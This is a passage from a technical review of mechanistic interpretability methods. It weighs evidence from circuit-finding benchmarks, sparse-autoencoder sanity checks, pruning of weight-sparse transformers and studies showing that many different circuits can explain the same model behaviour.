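*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables. It covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and a network with a planted circuit for the IOI task. The other tasks include two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

In the circuit track, each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. If $f(C_k)$ is the normalised score of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two summary scores are

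$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they don't match the model's behaviour. Only the circuit–model distance (CMD) measures that match, and it increases with any departure from the model. If every circuit scored 1.5, CPR would be 1.5, higher than the 1 for a perfect match, while CMD would be 0.5 instead of 0.

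Mueller and colleagues knew which edges belonged to the planted circuit, so they could check the edges directly. They report the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Planted edges ranked correctly | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 | CMD, IOI in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
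| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The version of EAP-IG that averages over inputs did best overall on CMD and CPR. Exact patching had the lowest CMD in GPT-2, but it ranked the planted edges worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave it too few examples because it is slow, and that the effect of removing one edge may be a poor guide to the effect of removing many. Information flow routes, which compares vectors without any intervention, matched GPT-2's outputs badly but ranked the planted edges as well as the best overall method. A method can evidently match outputs well but rank the right edges badly, or the reverse, though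 it is hard to know how often from one planted circuit.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report later entries from three teams. One team combined the edge scores from four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG over inputs. Another discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and got some of the lowest CMD scores. No method scored best on both measures. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits favoured the right answer, on average, more than twice as strongly as the model does, so it is not evidence of a better explanation. Arad and colleagues list no results on the planted circuit for the new methods, so it is unclear whether they are better at finding the right edges.

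### MIB and variables

For the variable track, Mueller and colleagues wrote down an algorithm for each task and looked for the parts of the model's activations that play the role of a given variable in the algorithm. They used interchange intervention accuracy to compare swapping the whole state, selected neurons, selected SAE latents, and directions learned with DAS. "Neurons" here means the individual numbers in the residual stream. They selected the neurons and the latents with the same procedure, so neither had an advantage. The table gives accuracy at the best layer for some of the variables.

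| Variable | Model | Whole state | Neurons | SAE latents | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice (colour questions) | Gemma | 77% | 84% | 65% | 93% |
| Position of the right choice (colour questions) | Llama | 68% | 73% | 65% | 91% |
| Continent of a city | Gemma | 62% | 71% | 72% | 85% |
| Country of a city | Llama | 53% | 59% | 57% | 64% |
| Carried one in addition | Gemma | 35% | 43% | 44% | 35% |
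| Carried one in addition | Llama | 45% | 58% | 55% | 65% |

SAE latents were generally no better than neurons, and they were clearly worse for the position of the right choice. This casts some doubt on the claim that latents are closer to the model's own variables than neurons are. DAS usually did best, but it was the only method trained on the algorithm under test, and it can exploit dormant pathways.

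Mueller and colleagues say the scores for the carried one may be poor because the models have no such variable, or because they store it in a non-linear form that these methods can't find. The first explanation is plausible for Llama, which seems to add using waves and might never carry a one. But when nobody knows which algorithm a model uses, a low score could mean either that the method is bad or that the researchers tested for the wrong algorithm.

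High scores can also be hard to interpret. In the shared task, one team extended DAS with non-linear functions and raised the best accuracy for the variable representing a city's country in Llama from 64% to 79%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods might find variables that the model doesn't contain, which Sutter and colleagues found can happen in untrained networks. Most of the gain came from a fairly simple function, which makes this slightly less likely, but running the same method on a version of Llama with random weights would be a better check.

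### Features with known directions

Researchers can plant features as well as circuits. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, each with a random direction. About 20 features were active at a time. They trained SAEs with the same number of latents and about 20 active, so the size and sparsity were right from the start, which nobody can arrange for a real model.

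They compared four designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active latents on every input. BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

| Features recovered | TopK | Other three designs |
|---|---|---|
| All features equally common | 99.9% | Almost none |
| Some features much rarer than others | 43% | 7–9% |

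When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200. The three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. When the features were not equally common, all four designs explained about 71%.

An SAE can rebuild activations without the right features because it has so many directions to choose from. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so it accounts for $0.35^2$, or 12%, of the vector's squared length. Choosing 20 directions one after another in this way would leave roughly $0.88^{20}$, or 8%, unexplained. A real encoder chooses directions less effectively, but the calculation shows that 71% is not hard to reach without the right features.

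A second problem is that some features are rarely active. In the setting with unequal features, the most common 9% account for about 59% of all activity, and the rarest 57% account for between 1% and 2%. Representing the rare features therefore improves the training objective very little, and all four designs recovered mainly the common ones.

Rarity can't explain the failures that occurred when the features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded there because its limit applies to every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. If BatchTopK can use 30 latents on a difficult input and 10 on an easy one, it can compensate for wrong directions on the inputs where they cause the most error. This explanation is untested, but TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features.

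Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK did better only because the set-up was simple, since it didn't stand out on real activations, but this inference is weak. TopK was also the best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, where the similarity between each feature and its closest latent averaged 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs. On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues could compare the designs only with standard scores, which their own experiments show to be poor indicators of feature recovery.

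### Autoencoders with random parts

For real models, whose features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs that could learn only part of what an SAE normally learns. One version had a frozen decoder, so the latents' directions stayed random. Another had a frozen encoder, so random weights determined which inputs favour each latent. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

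With the best version chosen for each test, these baselines scored 0.87 on the accuracy of written labels, where ordinary SAEs scored 0.90, and 0.73 on causal editing, where ordinary SAEs scored 0.72. The editing test copies latents from one city to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. Its score averages success at making the intended change and at preserving everything else, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5.

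The separate results are less dramatic for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing means using the single best latent to classify texts by a concept such as sentiment.

| | Ordinary | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

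The frozen decoder is little better at editing than doing nothing. Only the soft-frozen version equals the ordinary SAE, and its decoder directions are not entirely random. A latent can be useful without reaching a feature, although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the region that any latent can reach. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a feature perpendicular to it. The direction $0.8r + 0.6f$ stays within the limit on similarity to $r$ and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn when the latent should be active. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 with the feature, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

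The probing result is harder to dismiss. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, and the difference between 0.69 and 0.72 was not statistically significant over three training runs. At layer 19, even ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51 for editing, so the editing test could hardly have distinguished them from any baseline there. Across all models and layers, ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better in 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

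Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves, which seems right. A label score of 0.90 is weak evidence of a learned feature when an SAE that must stay near random directions gets 0.87. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the difference on each test.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

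Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the model rather than the SAE. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and in others they kept the trained token embeddings. They then trained SAEs as usual and had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE.

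Label scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, which fits an earlier result that label scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Other researchers had found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from text because useful chess concepts aren't necessarily rare.

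Random weights preserve much of the structure in text. Suppose an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists which few concepts are present and $D$ holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but not $z$, so an SAE can still recover $z$. In the simplest case, the token "dog" always has the same embedding, and a random layer maps it to a vector that depends only on "dog". "Dog" is then a correct label for a latent that represents that vector.

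A control supports this explanation. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, the label scores fell nearly to chance, even though the rest of the model was fully trained. Random layers may also add structure. In toy experiments, SAEs could use few latents to describe a random MLP's outputs even when the inputs had no sparse structure. Heap and colleagues don't know which effect matters more in the transformers.

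In a sense, the SAE describes the random network correctly, since that network carries information about which token it has read. But the label isn't evidence of something the model learned. A simple measure of how many different tokens activate a latent did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, they mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores don't show whether SAEs find more in trained models.

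### Models with mostly zero weights

Circuits have a similar problem, because a search can find a circuit that works even if the model doesn't use it. The clearest example comes from models meant to make circuits easy to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a researcher can follow without first training a dictionary.

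The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a pruning method learned which nodes to keep, where a node is a neuron or a single channel in an attention head or the residual stream. The method minimised a combination of task error and the number of nodes kept, and fixed each removed node at its average value. The resulting circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits from ordinary models with the same overall loss.

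The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects that a string has opened, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. Removing the circuit's nodes from the intact model badly damaged performance, so the model depends on them.

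Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a very long nested list should dilute the signal and cause the model to write one bracket instead of two. The full model did make this mistake on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the circuit's size, because the prediction was about the full model and could have been wrong.

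Such sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so they are unlikely to replace them. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models with maps to and from an ordinary model's activations. When they changed the sparse model's quotation mark channel and used the map to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model favoured the other quotation mark. They call this work preliminary and say that full confidence in any of the circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing.

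### Pruning a nonsense task

Another researcher repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable. About 10 nodes were enough for one ordinary task, in which the model had to predict "she" after "when Rita" and a short description, and "he" after the equivalent text about Leo.

The researcher then changed the right answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. Training on English shouldn't teach a model this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The nonsense task took three times as many nodes as the original, so circuit size is somewhat informative. But 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and someone who didn't know the task was nonsense might have accepted it as an explanation.

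Circuits for sensible tasks also worked differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and the task still worked because the remaining channels responded almost only to names. Some nodes also changed roles. One was active for male names in the full model but gave a negative signal for female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

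The most serious failure came from a simplified IOI task with sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". The training prompts always paired a man with a woman, so two rules fit them equally well: use the pronoun for the first name, or use the opposite of the pronoun for the second. The rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced circuits that reached the target error on the training prompts, but many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

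Layer normalisation helps to explain how so few nodes can suffice. Suppose many nodes together add 10 towards the right answer, in a state whose total length is 100. After rescaling to length one, the right direction has a strength of 0.1. If pruning keeps one node that adds 1, and the total length drops to 5, the strength after rescaling is 0.2, so the circuit looks stronger than the whole model. Fixing the scaling factors at their original values produced much larger circuits, which generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

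These results don't directly apply to the circuits Gao and colleagues published. The replication set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than using averages, but the researcher later thought averages might have been more faithful. The failures also concern the pruning method rather than sparse training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) partly avoids the problem by examining whether individual weights are interpretable, with an ordinary model, Pythia-70m, as a control. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are interpretable, unlike in the ordinary model.

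### Removing random or adversarial subsets

Pruning can leave out nodes that matter and still pass the standard test, because the test removes everything outside the circuit at once and the effects of the omitted nodes can cancel. Suppose a circuit adds 1 to the right answer's lead, and two nodes outside it add 5 and −5. Removing both nodes leaves the lead at 1, so the test misses the mistake, but removing only one of them changes the lead by 5 and exposes it.

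| Nodes removed | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Both | 1 |
| Only the node that adds 5 | −4 |
| Only the node that adds −5 | 6 |

The proposed solution is to remove random subsets of the outside nodes, or subsets chosen adversarially to disrupt the output as much as possible. If the nodes are irrelevant, the output should stay the same whichever ones are missing. This test is stricter than the usual one but easier to carry out than a proof covering every combination.

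The idea comes from parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights, not its activations, into simple parts. Braun and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach, and Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) developed a version that writes each weight matrix as a sum of components:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each component reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. The aim is to find components of which only a few matter on any one input. For each input, the method estimates an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every component, and then multiplies the component by

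$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. Training adjusts the components and the importances so that the network's output stays the same under these random changes. In the example above, the nodes that add 5 and −5 could not both get an importance of 0, because their random strengths would rarely cancel.

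Later versions replaced the random choices with adversarial ones. An unrestricted adversary can break even a faithful circuit by combining many small, accidental effects on a particular input. One remedy is to make it choose a single set of removals for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't exploit accidents specific to one input. Such tests are still needed when the weights are decomposed into components. Researchers who pruned graphs of these components in language models found that ordinary ablation could again produce almost any result they wanted with very few nodes.

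## Whether a behaviour has one circuit or many

A search that can find a small circuit for a nonsense task may also find several circuits for a real one. Suppose two circuits for the same behaviour share few edges but pass the same tests. Both might be faithful, because the model uses two routes to the answer. They might instead be partial descriptions of a single mechanism. Or neither might be faithful, because each works only when researchers switch off the rest of the model. An explanation is identifiable, in a sense borrowed from statistics, if the evidence and criteria in use single it out.

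### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria do this. They trained networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers first tried finding a circuit and then working out what it computes. They ran each part of the network by itself as a candidate circuit, and 85 of these circuits had perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that each gate's value followed from the gates that feed it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

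An invented network shows how one circuit can have several readings. Let two neurons in the first layer compute

$$h_1 = x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.5, \qquad h_2 = x_2 - 0.5x_1 + 0.5$$

and let the later layers output $\tfrac{2}{3}|h_1-h_2|$.

| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher counts $h_1$ as "on" above 0.75, "on" means "the first input is 1". If the cut-off is 1.25, "on" means "only the first input is 1". Both readings give the right answer every time if the same cut-offs are used for $h_2$, but under the lower cut-off the later layers compare the inputs, while under the higher one the first layer has already compared them.

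Swapping activations between inputs refutes both readings. Under the higher cut-off, moving $h_1$ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0) should give 0, but the output is 0.67, which is closer to 1. Under the lower cut-off, moving $h_1$ from (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1) should give 1, but the output is 0.33, which is closer to 0.

Méloux and colleagues also used such interchange interventions in the opposite approach, which starts from a stated algorithm. They listed 56 logical formulas for XOR and tested two of them on the example network. Both reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and together they had 159 perfect matches to the network's neurons. So even the stricter test did not identify a single algorithm or a single location for it.

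Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

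These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by one needless connection. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so it rules out few explanations. But the two formulas that fitted the same network are different algorithms, not different ways of drawing one circuit. Choosing the smallest explanation doesn't obviously help, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a reason to reject an entirely different account.

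### Two circuits for the same sentences

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for alternative circuits on purpose, mostly in GPT-2 small. Its search gives every edge $e$ a learned score $l_e$, which sets the probability $\sigma(l_e)$ of keeping that edge. Training rewards circuits that get the right answer, use few edges, and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding a circuit $R$, the researchers search again with an added penalty

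$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model. The penalty pushes the new search away from edges in $R$. For indirect objects, this produced two circuits.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy with all other edges set to zero | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

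The two circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. The penalty explains only part of the difference, since two searches without it, from different random starts, found circuits that overlapped by just 18.5%. Across 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Pairs of circuits for grammar tasks and the docstring task overlapped by 5% to 11%.

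Accuracy is a lenient standard here, because a circuit counts as right if it scores the right name above the wrong one by any margin. The researchers also tried another search method with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits for indirect objects shared 6% of their edges when the circuits only had to get the answer right, and 34% when they had to match the model's full output distribution. The paper treats the higher figure as misleading, because the full distribution includes more than the task. But a faithful explanation should match the model closely, and this requirement seems to rule out many of the alternative circuits.

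Zero ablation also makes alternative circuits easier to find, because a circuit can make up for the missing constant signals in ways that the intact model never uses. The researchers ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it tried the attention heads. With replacement activations from other prompts, 608 edges appeared in at least one circuit, and 174 of them (29%) appeared in every circuit. With zeros, 302 of the 6,951 selected edges (4%) appeared in every circuit, and the average circuit was six times as large.

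The accuracies in the table are also hard to reconcile with two independent routes. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, but the remaining model does no better than guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or B works by itself but fails when the model's other edges are present.

### A circuit with three edges

The researchers kept only the edges that many of these circuits shared, which left three edges that form a chain. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, it produces the right name 86.7% of the time.

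That head is one of the negative name movers in the original circuit, which lower the score of any name they attend to. With its query and key inputs set to zero, it should attend to all tokens equally. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" ahead. If this guess is right, the chain solves the task by counting names, and it would do no better than chance on prompts that mention both names twice. GPT-2 small still answers those prompts correctly about three times in four.

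In the intact model, cutting any one of the three edges leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two lowers it to about 31%. The paper concludes that no single edge is indispensable. But the edges form a chain, so cutting any one of them breaks it. The model can evidently do without the chain, so the drop in accuracy after a second cut needs a different explanation.

The paper also gives a theorem about why alternative circuits might exist. It treats each edge as adding a fixed amount to the scores of the possible answers. Very different sets of edges can then have nearly the same total, just as 1 + 6 equals 3 + 4. If the right answer's lead is large compared with the difference between the totals, both sets give the same answer. The proof ignores layer normalisation and assumes that effects add linearly, that the right answer has a minimum lead, and that each circuit's scores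 stay close to the model's.

The theorem assumes that the two matching sets of edges exist. A supporting argument shows that they must exist if there are far more possible circuits than distinguishable totals, but this condition is hard to meet. The proof counts one removable part for each head and MLP layer, or 156 in GPT-2 small, which allows about $10^{47}$ circuits. If each score can take ten distinguishable values, just 24 prompts with two names each allow $10^{48}$ combinations, more than the number of circuits. The theorem therefore shows how alternative circuits could arise, but only the experiments can show that GPT-2 has them.

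### Different edges, same function

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. Their prompts contain five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, after which the model should predict the target. They sorted words into four groups by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed control group. They ran ACDC three times for each group in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

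Circuits for the same word group shared between 39% and 80% of their edges, depending on the model. Circuits for different groups shared 1 to 3 percentage points less. This gap was statistically reliable, so someone comparing only edges might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

The functional tests don't support that conclusion. Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five groups, then added edges found for only one group. The added edges raised accuracy on the other groups by 81% to 97% as much as on the group they came from. Edges found for at least three groups closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit's accuracy in every model but the smallest. They also copied the residual stream from a prompt in one word group into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time,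 almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same group.

A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers as a positive control. In these models, a cue at the start of the prompt selects whether to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their edges, while circuits from repeated searches on the same rule shared 79%, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect mechanisms that use different kinds of components, but might miss subtler differences. The circuits also include or exclude each edge at all token positions at once, so they can't show whether word groups use the same edge at different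 positions.

These comparisons depend on scoring only the chosen edges. Accuracy rises when a test also keeps the other outgoing edges of the selected nodes, so even a badly incomplete circuit can look like a full explanation. In the largest Pythia model, keeping these extra edges raised accuracy from about 12% to about 97% for the edges common to all groups.

### Thousands of settings for one analysis

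If circuits depend on how researchers search for them, two competent analysts might describe the same model differently. Such differences matter if the descriptions have legal weight. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in those decisions.

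Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether circuits could supply such statements reliably. The study examined how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, and varied the search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, performance measure, size threshold, sentence templates and prompt sample, using options from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers contribute most and how many components take part.

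The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to many components, mostly in early layers, and the next most common (28%) attributed it to a few components, mostly in late layers. The statements still differed in 59.4% of pairs when the performance measure, the most influential setting, was fixed.

Much of this comes from differences in size, because the circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of the same size, and did the same for randomly chosen edges.

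| Pairs with different statements | Circuits found by a search | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same size, statement names only the layers | 27.1% | 38.2% |

Among circuits of equal size, the searches are clearly more consistent than chance. They look less consistent than chance when all sizes are compared together, but this is an artefact, because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every head and MLP layer and so always produces the same statement. The 27.1% is the best measure of disagreement about where the computation happens, but it averages very different cases. The rate was zero for circuits with 5,000 edges or more and between 34% and 58% for smaller ones, depending on their size.

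Mahale proposes that a provider should file such a statement only if at least 80% to 95% of defensible settings produce it. The most common statement here reached 41%, and a simpler version written for affected people reached 73%. Both figures come from one small model and one task, so they are a poor guide to what an analyst would find in a high-risk system. The rule is not part of the Act, which does not require circuits. It also measures agreement between settings, not faithfulness. Random circuits with 1,000 edges would pass it perfectly, though their statement would reveal nothing about how GPT-2 finds the name. A provider who relies on a circuit could still reasonably report how the statement changes under other settings.

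### Whether the circuits are interchangeable

Mahale also tested whether different circuits get the same prompts right. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. Circuits with similar accuracy will often agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. Makou and colleagues conclude that theirs are.

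| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying from a repeated sequence | Indirect objects |
| What varied | Words in the prompts | Analysis settings |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 73% of the model's own | From 51% to 95%, depending on size |
| Main evidence | Edges found for one word group help with others | Circuits are right on different prompts |

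Many of Mahale's circuits don't explain the behaviour. A third of them have only ten edges, and the smallest circuits choose the right name no more often than chance. Disagreement among circuits that can't do the task is weak evidence about whether working circuits share a mechanism. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes at which circuits were right 95% of the time, so the failures of small circuits can't fully explain the disagreement.

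Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the four larger models, where average accuracy was between 88% and 96%. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on $0.88^2 + 0.12^2$, or 79%, of prompts. At 96% accuracy they would agree on 92%. The high agreement therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result, because these circuits may also make unrelated errors. The case for interchangeability has to rest on the transfer of edges between word groups. The results are compatible if circuits share a core that usually produces the right answer and differ in their remaining edges, which affect which prompts they get wrong.

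To settle the matter, researchers would need to apply both sets of tests to the same circuits, using only circuits of similar size that match the model closely. They would also need to compare logit differences on each prompt, as well as right and wrong answers. This would show whether the circuits behave alike, but not whether the model uses them. Makou and colleagues point out that evidence for several independent pathways would have to come from targeted ablation of several circuits. For two circuits A and B, the main possibilities predict different results when the circuits are ablated in the otherwise intact model.

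| What the model uses | Remove edges found only in A | Remove edges found only in A or only in B | Remove shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate routes | Still works | Fails | Still works |
| One mechanism built on the shared edges | Still works | Mostly works | Fails |
| Neither circuit | Still works | Still works | Still works |

Existing tests mostly remove a whole circuit, including the shared edges, so they can't distinguish the cases in the top two rows. Replacing activations with ones from similar prompts would be better than setting them to zero, and removing random sets of edges would serve as a control. Self-repair could still make the results harder to interpret.

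### Redundancy and coarser descriptions

Some researchers would expect a behaviour to have several circuits because models are redundant. GPT-2 small has backup heads, and Yavuz found non-overlapping groups of neurons that could each flip an answer. If a model has two routes to the same behaviour, a circuit that covers only one is incomplete but not false. A faithful explanation would describe both routes and how much each contributes in a normal run.

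However, finding different circuits in two searches doesn't establish this kind of redundancy. In the Pythia models, about 90% of the edges found for only one word group appeared in just one of three repeated searches. If these edges were part of a separate route for those words, they should have appeared more often. The search could probably have kept or dropped most of them with little effect.

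Another reply is that circuits may be similar at a coarser level even if their edges differ. The two circuits for indirect objects from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* share only 4.1% of their edges but 64.2% of their nodes. The node overlap is weaker support than it seems, because each circuit includes about 70% of all nodes, and random sets of nodes of those sizes would overlap by about 54%.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a similar problem in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers are consistent across examples, but they are not specific to a task. They consist largely of the same MLP layers across tasks, which may be why they are consistent. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

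The copying task gives a better example. In the largest Pythia model, 25 heads attend from the end of the prompt to the word they should copy, and all of them have edges in the core common to every word group. "Find the earlier occurrence and copy the next word" is a stable description, and it is specific enough to be falsifiable. This resembles SAE latents that change with the random seed but span a similar space. But describing the algorithm instead of the circuit doesn't always restore agreement, since two different algorithms passed the same interchange tests in the XOR network.

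Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different terms but predict the same results. If an explanation only has to help people predict or control a network, several may serve equally well. But if someone claims that a network computes XOR by one particular mechanism, it matters that a rival account passes the same tests.

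## Prediction and practical use as evidence

When several explanations fit the same evidence, new predictions can help researchers choose between them. A true explanation of a mechanism should predict behaviour that wasn't used to develop the explanation. For example, Wang and colleagues used the IOI circuit to find prompts that cause errors, and Gao and colleagues predicted from a circuit that their model would make mistakes on long nested lists. A true explanation should also suggest changes to the model that simpler methods can't make.

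A successful prediction is stronger evidence for an explanation when it was unlikely to come true anyway. Suppose a model fails on 1% of ordinary prompts, and an explanation picks out ten prompts on which it should fail. If the model fails on all ten, luck is a very unlikely reason. The number of predictions the researcher tried also matters, because some of many predictions will come true by luck, just as some irrelevant latents pass when researchers test thousands.

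Practical success is weaker evidence, because a tool can work without a true explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. A true explanation can also have little practical use. The explanation of how networks perform modular addition is among the best supported in the field, but Nanda and colleagues could not use it to predict when a network would start to generalise.

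### Steering and detecting concepts

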